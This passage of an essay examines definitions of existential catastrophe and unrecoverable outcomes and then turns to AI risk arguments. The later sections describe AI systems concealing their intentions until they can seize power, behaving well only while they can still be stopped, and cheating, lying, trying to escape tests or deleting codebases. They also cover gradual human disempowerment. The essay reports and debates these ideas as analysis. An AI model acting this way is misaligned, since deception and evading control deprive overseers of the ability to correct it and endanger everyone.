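Morone and Woodhouse consider this close to an ideal method, but they acknowledge that the risks were unusually easy to contain and test. Nuclear regulators at first relied on a strong building around each reactor to contain whatever an accident released. As reactors grew larger in the 1960s, regulators could no longer be sure the buildings would hold, so they had to put more effort into preventing meltdowns. Risks to the atmosphere can't be physically contained in this way.

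The reply also assumes that people know which hazards could cause the unacceptable loss. If they don't, they must either take precautions against many harmless things, as Wildavsky feared, or leave the one serious danger to trial and error.

Whether a loss defeats correction also depends on who would do the correcting. A passenger who dies in a plane crash can never correct anything again, but the aviation industry can learn from the death even though it can't undo it. Likewise, a disaster that destroyed one country would end that country's ability to correct its mistakes, while other countries could still learn from it. If humanity were destroyed, nobody would be left to learn from it, which is why the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord reject trial and error for risks on that scale.

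## What Toby Ord means by an unrecoverable outcome

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that existential risks require "foresight rather than trial and error" because humanity would get no second chance if the disaster happened. He excludes disasters from which humanity would eventually recover, including new dark ages, however terrible. His argument therefore depends on what it means for humanity to be unable to recover.

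### Ord's definition and its three kinds

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens to destroy it. For Ord, this potential is roughly every future still open to us, including those that would need technology nobody has invented yet. He compares humanity to a child with a good life ahead. If the parents never send the child to school, the child may not suffer at the time, but much of that good life is already out of reach.

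Ord would also count as "humanity" a species that evolved from us, or artificial minds that we created, as long as they could make as much of the future as we could. He doesn't count the ruin of a single country or culture as an existential catastrophe.

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the outcome humanity gets locked into. The outcomes are extinction, an unrecoverable collapse in which humans survive without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value.

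Ord uses "collapse" to mean that people everywhere lose writing, cities and law, and go back to living as they did before farming. He thinks survivors would probably rebuild, because civilisation has arisen independently at least seven times and they would still have crops and livestock. They could also reforge old railway tracks, which is easier than smelting iron from ore. A collapse would be unrecoverable only if something prevented rebuilding, such as environmental damage so severe that people could do little but wander in search of food. If too few people survived to sustain a population, Ord would call the result extinction. Estimates of the number needed range from hundreds to tens of thousands.

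Formation Research's *what is lock in* quotes three types of unrecoverable dystopia from Ord's book. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the system, but its structure makes it "almost impossible" for people to coordinate to change it. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes the system on everyone else. In a desired dystopia, people want the world they have, but they are misguided, and it falls far short of what they could have achieved. One of Ord's examples is a world where people never recognise some serious injustice and so perpetuate it forever.

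Humanity could keep all its options but never use them well. Ord doesn't call that an existential catastrophe, although the result might be just as bad.

### "Some remote chance of recovery"

Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002. His best-known definition, from about ten years later, covers the risk that intelligent life originating on Earth dies out too early or suffers "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential". Ord's definition is shorter because it doesn't mention extinction separately, since extinction would destroy the potential anyway, and it omits the word "permanent". Ord still intends the loss to be permanent, and explains that once a possibility has closed, it doesn't open again.

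Ord's definition covers nearly complete destruction of humanity's potential, including cases in which there remains "some remote chance of recovery", although its wording, taken literally, would require recovery to be impossible. He deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but says that very little of our potential can be left. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* proposes making this explicit by defining the catastrophe as the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential.

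Ord also remarks that dystopias must eventually end, so he can't require one to last forever. He counts entering a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if its end is much more likely to bring extinction or collapse than a return to humanity's former prospects. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives an example that shows why. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the damage was done when the regime took power, because after that something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

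Ord judges whether an outcome is unrecoverable by the probability of recovery. Suppose one regime lasts five thousand years but will almost certainly leave people as free and capable as they were before, while another lasts two hundred years but will almost certainly end in a war that kills everyone. Only the shorter regime is an existential catastrophe by his test, because only it makes recovery very unlikely.

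Potential can also shrink by tiny amounts. Ord notes that galaxies move beyond our reach every year as the universe expands, and he puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion. At that rate, a century of delay would shrink our potential by about one fifty-millionth. This loss is permanent but far too small to be an existential catastrophe.

### Three readings of "potential"

We need some way of measuring our potential to say that most of it has gone. Ord chose not to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode released soon after the book, he first describes potential as the set of all the futures that humanity could bring about, and then as the value of the "best realistically realizable worlds". The second description is more useful because the set also includes futures full of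 war and torture, which nobody would regret losing.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves compares several ways to make the idea precise. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers three things that "potential" might mean:

- the value of the best future that is still possible
- the expected value of the future, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is
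- the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can

On the best-future reading, an existential catastrophe is an event that makes all the best futures impossible. Greaves objects that perhaps no event does this. Even if every human died, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom for atom. This is even less likely than all the air in a box gathering in one half by itself, but it is possible. The best future would therefore still be possible after extinction, so the definition wouldn't count extinction as a loss of potential, which makes it useless for Ord's purposes.

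One reply is to ignore freak events and count only realistic possibilities, as Ord does in the podcast. Greaves answers that whether a possibility is realistic depends on how probable it is. Once probabilities matter, it is more natural to use all of them than to draw a line between realistic and unrealistic futures. For example, if the line were at 1%, a 1.1% chance of a wonderful future would preserve all of our potential, while a 0.9% chance would preserve none of it.

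The reading that assumes humanity acts as well as it can seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "potential". A talented student who never studies still has potential, even if everyone expects the student to fail. But Greaves points out that many existential catastrophes are catastrophes because people won't act well afterwards. If everyone under a world dictatorship did the best thing possible, the dictators would resign immediately, so on this reading the dictatorship would destroy hardly any potential.

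A defender could exclude the dictators and ask how well everyone else could do. That might work for an enforced dystopia, in which even a perfectly organised resistance would probably fail, but not for a desired dystopia, where nobody is holding the population back and people could leave by changing their minds.

Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value. I think she is right that this handles the dictatorship better, but it also blurs Ord's distinction between destroying potential and wasting it. Suppose a popular movement persuades everyone to give up science, and they remain free to resume it but almost certainly never will. The expected value of the future falls just as it would if a tyrant had banned science, but one could argue that these people still have their potential and are wasting it.

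### A dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch

Greaves tests these readings on an imagined case. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. People have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it.

The best-future reading gives the wrong answer here even if we ignore quantum physics. On that reading, the takeover destroys no potential, because a successful revolt could still lead to the best future. Yet people would have almost as much reason to prevent this takeover as to prevent one that no revolt could end.

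On the expected-value definition, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × (E(now) − E(X)).

E(now) is the expected value of the future on the evidence available before the event. E(C) is the expected value if C happened, and E(X) is the expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. The left side is the loss that C would cause, and the bracket on the right is the value of humanity's survival. The fraction α sets how large the loss must be. Greaves suggests that either 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

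To apply this to the dictatorship, we can invent some values. Let immediate extinction be worth 0 and the future as it stands before the takeover be worth 100. If the regime lasts until humanity dies out, the future is worth 2. If people overthrow it, they regain prospects worth 100. After the takeover, the expected value is

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98.

The loss from the takeover is therefore 97.02, or about 97% of what survival was worth, and the takeover is an existential catastrophe whether α is 90% or 50%. The same calculation works for other chances of overthrow.

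| Chance of overthrow | Expected value after the takeover | Share lost | Catastrophe if α is 90%? | Catastrophe if α is 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 98% | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 2.98 | 97% | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 6.90 | 93% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 11.80 | 88% | No | Yes |
| 40% | 41.20 | 59% | No | Yes |
| 60% | 60.80 | 39% | No | No |

With these values, the takeover stops being an existential catastrophe once the chance of overthrow reaches about 8% if α is 90%, or about 49% if α is 50%. Ord's phrase "remote chance" fits the 8% threshold much better, since few people would call a 40% chance of recovery remote.

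The result also depends on how bad life under the regime is. If life were miserable enough to make the future worth −50, which is worse than extinction, the loss from the takeover would be 148.5. A 10% chance of overthrow would then no longer prevent the takeover from being an existential catastrophe, even with α at 90%.

### When people escape, or lose their last hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had used a similar case in 2015 to argue for a definition based on expected value. They imagined a world regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping, and asked whether Bostrom's definition covers it. If it doesn't, the definition leaves out the sort of event people should try hardest to prevent. If it does, and humanity later escapes, a "permanent" loss has turned out to be temporary. They trace the problem to treating potential as something people either have or lack.

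A definition based on expected value avoids this problem because expected value can fall and then rise again. The takeover is an existential catastrophe when it happens, even if people later escape it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future. In the worked example, a successful revolt would raise expected value from 2.98 back to 100.

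They also say that if the hope of escape later disappears, humanity suffers a second existential catastrophe, because it loses most of the expected value that remained. This is true only if life under the regime is worth almost nothing. In the example, losing the 1% chance of escape lowers expected value from 2.98 to 2, a loss of about a third. If the regime's future were worth 0.1 instead of 2, the loss would be about 91% of what remained, but only about 1 of the original 100 units. Measuring each loss against what remains can therefore classify a very small loss as an existential catastrophe, just like the takeover.

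### The secret lock-in

In Greaves's other case, a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, so everyone else may go on hoping for as long as humanity lasts.

This case is a problem for anyone who relies on correcting mistakes after noticing them. People notice the harm at once but can't tell that it is permanent, so they may spend centuries on revolts that cannot succeed.

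It also raises the question of when the catastrophe happens. Suppose the public eventually discovers that the regime is permanent. Before the discovery, they thought there was a 10% chance of this and a 90% chance that they would overthrow the regime. With the same values as before, the expected value of their future was 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.2. After the discovery, it is 2. Judged by this fall in expected value, the discovery was an existential catastrophe, but it only revealed a disaster that had already happened.

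Greaves avoids this result by calculating E(C) from what would follow if C were made to happen, rather than from what people should expect once they learn that C has happened. Philosophers use this method, called counterfactual imaging, in decision theory to separate what an act causes from what it is merely evidence for. Making people believe that the regime is permanent wouldn't make it so, so the chance that it is permanent stays at 10%, the expected value stays at 90.2, and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

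Suppose people had also thought beforehand that any dictatorship that took over would have a 10% chance of being permanent. If the event is "a dictatorship takes over", expected value falls from 100 to 90.2, which is too small a drop to count. If the event is "a dictatorship takes over and can never be removed", it falls to 2. Whether the takeover counts therefore depends on how the event is described, as Sunstein found with irreversibility in general.

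Objective chances would avoid this difficulty, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord had those in mind in 2015. The real chance of recovery collapses when the regime takes over, whatever anyone believes. But Greaves notes that if the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the actual future always has a chance of 1 at the most detailed level. The definition would have to use chances from a less detailed description of the world, like President Kennedy's estimate that the risk of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". It isn't obvious which level of description to choose, so she leans towards probabilities based on evidence. But the objective chance matters more to people who hope to correct a mistake, because a revolt doesn't become more likely to succeed when the rebels are badly informed.

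### Permanence and Ord's later suggestion

An event can also destroy enormous value without harming humanity's later prospects. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and keeps them in constant torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value would be as great as from extinction. Under the formula, this would therefore be an existential catastrophe, even though humanity's future after 2200 would be as promising as ever.

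To exclude such cases, Greaves adds a condition to her preferred definition, which requires the "permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She explains a permanent loss as one that lowers expected welfare across the whole of humanity's future. Recovery doesn't have to be impossible, or the dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would no longer qualify. The dictatorship meets her condition because people's expected welfare would still be very low in every later century.

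Greaves reports that Ord and Cotton-Barratt have since both suggested to her, in correspondence, that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. It would identify existential catastrophes without using words such as "value" or "desirable", which might make them easier to discuss in scientific settings where people avoid value judgements. Greaves doubts that this would help much, because people with different values would still disagree, either about which events are existential catastrophes or about how bad they are.

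Parts of Ord's idea can be described without value judgments. Formation Research quotes the researcher Lukas Finnveden, who calls a feature of the world locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. Like Ord's test, this definition relies on probability and doesn't require change to be impossible. But it applies equally to a lasting tyranny and a lasting ban on slavery, so people still have to judge which kinds of lock-in destroy humanity's potential.

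## How unrecoverable outcomes differ from irreversible losses

A loss is strictly irreversible if no agent could ever undo it. An outcome is unrecoverable in Ord's sense if humanity has at most a remote chance of regaining its potential. An event can meet either condition without meeting the other.

| | Humanity keeps most of its potential | Humanity loses nearly all of its potential |
|---|---|---|
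| Strictly irreversible | A beetle species dies out, and nobody kept its DNA | Humanity dies out, or a dictatorship that nobody can ever end takes over the world |
| Reversible in principle | A worldwide recession | A world dictatorship that people have a 1% chance of overthrowing |

People lose much less with the beetle than under the dictatorship they have a 1% chance of escaping. Nobody will ever study that beetle again, but humanity still has almost every future that was open to it before. The dictatorship makes most of the futures worth having very unlikely.

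Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), similarly distinguishes endurable risks from terminal ones. People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it, so even a permanent loss can be endurable. His examples include threats to biodiversity and a Nazi-style regime that lasts ten years. A terminal disaster kills its victims or permanently cripples their prospects. It might be a life sentence for one person or genocide for a people. Existential risks are terminal for humanity as a whole.

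Civilisation can survive the beetle's extinction only because so little depends on the beetle. If every staple crop needed the beetle for pollination, its extinction might end civilisation.

The two cases also differ in how certain the loss is. If a museum found frozen cells of the beetle, its extinction might no longer be strictly irreversible, but humanity's prospects would hardly change. If the chance of overthrowing the regime rose from 1% to 60%, the takeover would no longer be an existential catastrophe, although it was already reversible in principle at 1%.

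Even a remote chance of recovery is worth pursuing. In the earlier example, the future was worth 100 before the takeover and 2 under a lasting regime, so raising the chance of overthrow from 1% to 2% would be worth 0.98, or almost 1% of the future's value before the takeover. Nobody can similarly raise the chance of recovering the beetle.

### Trial and error without a second try

Bostrom describes the usual approach to risk as seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience. He argues that this can't work for existential risks, because people couldn't learn from a mistake after making it. They must anticipate new threats and pay to prevent them before anything has gone wrong.

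He adds that past disasters are a poor guide to existential catastrophes. People developed their attitudes to risk by living through epidemics, wars, earthquakes and accidents such as Chernobyl, none of which decided humanity's long-term fate. Nobody has witnessed an existential catastrophe, so people may not fear one as much as they should.

In Ord's version of the argument, humanity would get no second chance, so its institutions must ensure that such a catastrophe never happens. This standard is demanding, because even a 50% chance of avoiding one for a million years would require keeping the average risk per century below about 1 in 14,000.

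However, people can learn from errors that nearly happened. Ord describes one from October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when American warships dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had lost radio contact and didn't know whether war had begun. The captain ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines sent to Cuba, their agreement would have been enough for a launch. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused to agree.

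People can learn from near misses without suffering the loss, but only if they hear about them, and the public heard nothing about B-59 for decades. Some existential risks may give no such warning.

Even lessons from disasters with many survivors can fade. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Ord says that trial and error works only while people still feel the pain of the last error. He didn't consider Covid-19 a plausible existential threat or think it was comparable to the 1918 flu.

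Bostrom's reason, that nobody could learn from the error, fits extinction best, because people survive a collapse or a dystopia and some of them may understand what went wrong.

| Outcome | What people know afterwards | What prevents correction |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nothing | Nobody is left |
| Unrecoverable collapse | That civilisation fell, and perhaps why | They lack the means to rebuild |
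| Enforced dystopia | That their rulers oppress them | The rulers can defeat almost any revolt |
| Undesired dystopia | That nobody wants the system | They can't coordinate to change it |
| Desired dystopia | Little or nothing | They see no reason to change |

*Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that a desired dystopia could begin without a jump in deaths or any economic damage. For example, if people replaced themselves with machines they wrongly believed could feel, perhaps nobody would ever recognise the catastrophe.

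Ord's version of the argument covers every row, because people who understand a mistake but can't act on what they know have no second chance. But when people survive, anyone who uses this argument has to show that the survivors would have no second chance.

### Would a collapsed civilisation recover?

The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans, yet civilisation there did not collapse. Some historians think the plague even helped to bring about the Industrial Revolution, because it left survivors with more resources each and made labour expensive enough to replace with machines. By contrast, Bostrom notes that genocide annihilated several American Indian nations. No disaster has yet destroyed civilisation everywhere at once, so these cases are only a rough guide to what would happen if one did.

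The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has assessed whether the survivors of a worldwide collapse would die out within about a generation. She starts from a population of eight billion.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe climate disruption | Very unlikely |
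| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate disruption | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None | Becomes more likely than not within this range |

Extinction is unlikely in most of these cases because as few as 100 to 1,000 people might be enough to repopulate the Earth. If eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, it is about 45%.

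As Rodriguez acknowledges, this calculation assumes that one group's fate doesn't affect another's. If there were a 5% chance of something that would kill every group, such as decades without a harvest anywhere, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% no matter how many groups there were.

The survivors would also have to rebuild. In a draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez considers survivors who have returned to hunting and gathering. Farming began independently in several places after the last ice age, so she expects it to return quickly wherever the climate allows. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, and historians disagree about whether ancient Rome or Song China came close to one. Her best guess is that if history ran again, industry would typically appear about 10,000 years after farming. If Britain was unusually lucky, the average gap could be 90,000 years.

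Survivors would have ruins, books and some remembered skills. Rodriguez estimates that these would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster than humanity's first industrialisation. She thinks it would take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000 years. Given her estimate that natural disasters have a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping people out each year, the chance that they would recover first is between 97% and 99.99%.

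These percentages offer limited reassurance because they include only the risk of natural extinction. They are based on the assumption that people who survive long enough will always rebuild, so even a recovery that took 250,000 years would have a 75% chance of success. It is harder to judge whether something could stop survivors from rebuilding at all.

The most discussed possible obstacle to recovery is a shortage of fuel and ore. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that people may already have used up too much of the coal, oil and minerals that a primitive society could reach. *Irrecoverable collapse* argues that this depletion would prevent industry from restarting along its original path, but leaves open whether charcoal could replace coal.

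Rodriguez is less worried, largely because of research by Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about rebuilding civilisation. A single American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. Survivors could reach such coal without particularly advanced technology. The chemical industry needs sulphur, and people have already mined most of the easily accessible volcanic sulphur, but survivors could get it from pyrite. They could also salvage metal, since some iron and steel objects would last for thousands of years.

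This argument depends on some coal being left. MacAskill (2022) knew of hardly any detailed studies of recovery, but recommended an essay in which Dartnell concludes that reindustrialising without fossil fuels would be difficult. The chance of recovering from a future collapse may therefore depend on how much accessible coal people burn before it happens.

Survivors might also lose knowledge. Rodriguez describes how islanders in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, and how Europeans mostly forgot how to make concrete for many centuries, even though the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. She thinks books make such losses less likely today. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, some 80,000 of which are in countries with very dry regions that would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books in dry places could last for centuries, although they can't teach every practical skill.

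When Rodriguez published the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong and that she had become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. Temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to today's levels, and humanity might stagnate for millennia. In that case, damage to the climate, though slowly reversible, could make a collapse unrecoverable.

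Her estimates also concern technology, and a society could rebuild its factories without regaining its potential, because it might be crueller than ours or more likely to destroy itself. If industry had a 97% chance of returning but humanity's prospects afterwards were half as good as before, the future would keep about 49% of its expected value. Recovery from most collapses still seems more likely than not, but the evidence doesn't justify confidence close to 99.99%.

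### Whether "unrecoverable" is a useful category

Some critics would drop the category of unrecoverable outcomes. They start from Ord's own view that an unrecoverable dystopia must eventually end, most likely in extinction or collapse. People stuck in a permanent collapse would never settle other planets, so they too would die out far sooner than they might have. These critics conclude that most of the loss comes from dying out early, and they therefore treat "unrecoverable" outcomes as slow forms of premature extinction.

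The critics also object that every setback changes the chance of a good future, and that there is no natural point at which recovery becomes "remote". Even a financial crisis might make extinction slightly more likely. Since nobody can estimate these chances well, humanity might already be in an unrecoverable state without knowing it.

*Fruit picking as an existential risk* instead measures every setback on one scale. Its unit is the expected value that humanity would lose by dying out today, so most lesser catastrophes count as a fraction of a unit.

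This scale is better for choosing between risks. Suppose one risk has a 1% chance of destroying 90% of the future's value, while another has a 10% chance of destroying 20%. Only the first would be an existential catastrophe, but its expected loss is 0.9% of the future's value, compared with 2% for the second. If preventing either risk took the same resources, it would be better to prevent the second.

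Greaves's definition addresses much of this criticism, although she wasn't replying to it. She measures losses as fractions of the value of humanity's survival, and calls only the largest "existential catastrophes". She accepts that the cut-off is vague, and thinks it should be, because the concept is vague. Doctors similarly find it useful to talk about fevers, although body temperature has no natural cut-off either.

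The category also helps people decide whether to rely on correcting a mistake later. They can sensibly include recovery in their plans if they would have a 95% chance of it, but they have to prevent the mistake if the chance would be 1%. For cases in between, they need to do a calculation, as the critics recommend.

Not every unrecoverable outcome involves dying out early. One of Greaves's examples is extreme climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer. A regime could also make people miserable for exactly as long as they would otherwise have flourished. The critics would still need a category for such outcomes, though they could reply that these have little to do with existence and need another name.

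### Can ordinary losses add up to an unrecoverable outcome?

Suppose each loss in a series removes 1% of the future's remaining value. No single loss would be an existential catastrophe, but 69 of them would remove half the value, and 230 would remove 90%. Someone who judged each loss separately would never notice a catastrophe, as with the stock that shrank by 5% in every cycle.

However, very few irreversible losses would destroy close to 1% of the future's value. A thousand beetle species could die out with almost no effect on humanity's prospects. Bostrom left biodiversity loss off his list of likely causes of human extinction because he thought it too improbable a cause.

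Losses are more dangerous together when they weaken the same defence. One tonne of coal can be replaced by another until people have burned all the coal that survivors of a collapse could reach. That loss might do no harm for centuries and become serious only if civilisation fell. Maheshwari describes a similar combination in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book. A pandemic might not destroy humanity's future by itself, but it could help cause a permanent collapse if people had also failed to deal with other risks.

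Gradual changes can also become hard to stop. Bostrom uses the word "whimper" for a future in which civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses nearly everything people value. For example, a race to settle space might favour whoever spent all their resources on sending out more settlers. He thinks people might be unable to stop such a process once it had begun, so they may have to prevent it from starting.

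In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a 2025 essay for the research group Forethought, MacAskill argues that this century could settle some very important questions for an extremely long time. An outcome is path-dependent if it could have gone differently and earlier events determined which way it went, as with the layout of typewriter keys. Many people doubt that small events can matter for so long, because the effects of most past decisions seem to have faded. MacAskill responds that new technology could remove the usual causes of change. For instance, advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and rulers might no longer die of old age.

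If he is right, small losses can matter by affecting which institutions or values become permanent, but almost anything could do that. Greaves imagines someone helping a stranger across the road, which changes who is later born and leads, a century later, to a permanent dictatorship. Nobody could have foreseen this, and it would be odd to call the helpful act a catastrophe. She suggests one could exclude such cases by counting only effects that are reasonably predictable, or that would still have followed if the details had been slightly different.

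Reversible losses can predictably make a permanent dictatorship more likely. Suppose that, over thirty years, a country's courts lose their independence, its newspapers close and its elections become a formality. People can reverse each of these changes while they can still remove the government, but not if the government then uses AI to make itself impossible to remove.

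## Which kinds of loss AI failures are said to cause

Warnings about AI range from wrongly refused loans to human extinction, and people call losses across much of that range "irreversible". A bank can reverse a loan refusal the next day, but some researchers expect a single failure to leave nobody able to correct anything. Others expect people to give up their influence so gradually that no step looks final.

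### A single attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity will get only one attempt to align a superintelligent AI system, that is, to give it goals that people could safely live with. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. The institute wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

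*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, separates the time before AI systems could kill everyone from the time after. Its argument has roughly five steps.

1. Someone builds an AI system that could kill everyone, or stop people from changing its goals, if it tried.
2. Developers have to align the system before it has that power.
3. They can run only tests that people would survive if the system failed, so they can't test it in the conditions that matter.
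4. Nobody understands AI well enough to be confident that a system aligned in safe conditions will stay aligned in dangerous ones.
5. If it doesn't stay aligned, nobody will be left, or able, to correct the mistake.

Safe tests are a poor guide to how an AI system would behave if it could seize power, because the system can take its chances of success into account. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing a co-worker, Bob, for the job of dictator of a country by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away. Developers could try to trick a weaker AI system into thinking that it could seize power, but that would test only systems that people can fool.

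Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). One of his examples is Viking 1, a NASA lander that had worked on Mars for six years. Nobody could go and repair it, so its engineers had designed it to receive new software by radio. In November 1982, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. After that, the lander couldn't receive any more updates, including one that might have fixed the antenna.

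Extinction would be strictly irreversible, but the argument also applies to lesser losses. It requires only that people lose the ability to correct mistakes and have at most a remote chance of regaining it. The fault on Viking 1 was a software error that a technician standing beside the lander could probably have fixed, but nobody was there to do it. Similarly, an AI system that had taken over could prevent people from repairing damage that was otherwise reversible.

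The evidence is mostly indirect. Yudkowsky and Soares cite AI models that have cheated, lied or tried to escape in tests, and they draw analogies with space probes and wars. These examples show that careful people can fail in new conditions, but they don't show how likely this particular failure is. A review in Lawfare concludes that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

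### What weaker systems can teach

Many critics accept that there will be a first attempt that matters, but think developers can learn a great deal before it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took this position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to an earlier list of Yudkowsky's arguments. He thinks researchers can study in advance how an AI system might behave well only to deceive its developers. He also expects developers to keep training systems as they gradually become more capable, so alignment methods wouldn't have to keep working through one drastic leap in capability.

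Christiano still thinks, however, that there is a good chance of an abrupt AI takeover that people would have little opportunity to resist. He also points out that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures may not force them to solve it in time.

In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier (2025) argues that the claim that there is only one attempt assumes present systems can teach us nothing about superintelligence. She thinks people will have more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't depend on rapid progress. In a comment on *contra collier on iabied*, a response to her review, Collier conceded that some of her wording had been too extreme, but maintained that the book's scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first artificial general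 intelligence and earlier systems.

In the online debate *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, an alignment researcher makes a similar point by changing the story about Bob. The researcher argues that in practice, many generations of Bobs would work as interns, then managers and perhaps mayors before anyone could make one a dictator. The danger would stay hidden only if all the Bobs concealed their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher thinks it is much more likely that people would see failures of growing size, so if humanity still failed, it would have had "many shots and missed them all".

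Another participant replies that a system clever enough to take over would also be clever enough not to reveal itself early. The researcher doubts that one generation of systems would wait quietly for a later one to act. The disagreement matters because early failures can warn people only if some untrustworthy systems act before they are sure of winning.

Joe Carlsmith notes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, usually by practising in safer conditions similar enough to the real ones. The dispute is therefore about how similar weaker AI systems are to the ones that could take over. The AI researcher Sam Marks, commenting on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, assigns some risk of irrecoverable catastrophe to each level of capability, and expects work on weaker systems to reduce that risk substantially.

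Learning a lot may still not be enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system could go wrong in ten independent ways once it was able to take over, and earlier work had a 90% chance of finding and fixing each. The chance of fixing all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a 99% chance for each, it would be about 90%. But if a single discovery would fix all ten, a 90% chance of making it would be a 90% chance of success. Nobody has measured these chances for real systems.

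Yudkowsky seems right that practising on weaker systems doesn't give people a second attempt at the strongest one. But failure is close to certain only if very little of what they learn carries over, and the example of space probes can't show how much will.

### Warnings that people don't act on

Early failures also help only if people respond well to them. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. Engineers traced the probable cause to worn insulation on a wire near a leaky cooling line, and NASA later landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers typically retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without working out exactly what went wrong.

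Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the damage will grow in proportion to the danger. An AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. People may see many small failures, get used to them and have no clear reason to stop before the last one. They might draw the wrong lesson even from a disaster. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that they needed to build smarter systems quickly to defend against the next one.

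Their main precedent is Covid-19. As of August 2025, experiments that make viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted around the world, even though scientists couldn't agree on whether a laboratory accident had caused the pandemic. That uncertainty might have seemed reason enough to ban such experiments.

Companies do correct some faults. In 2023, a Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney tried to break up a journalist's marriage, and Collier points out that such open hostility has since become very rare. She agrees that the methods used to reduce it might not work on more capable systems. One participant in the online debate would find companies' plans more plausible if today's models almost never lied or deleted whole codebases. Another warns against aiming for that, because researchers can easily mistake a falling failure rate for progress on the underlying problem.

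On this version of the argument, the early losses could all be reversible. A company can apologise for a rude chatbot and restore a deleted codebase from a backup. Fixing these failures could make people too confident, because it would show only that correction works while the systems can't resist it.

### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that many small improvements in AI could end human influence over the economy, culture and government. People influence these systems through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and also because the systems need them. For instance, a government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers can't ignore them for long.

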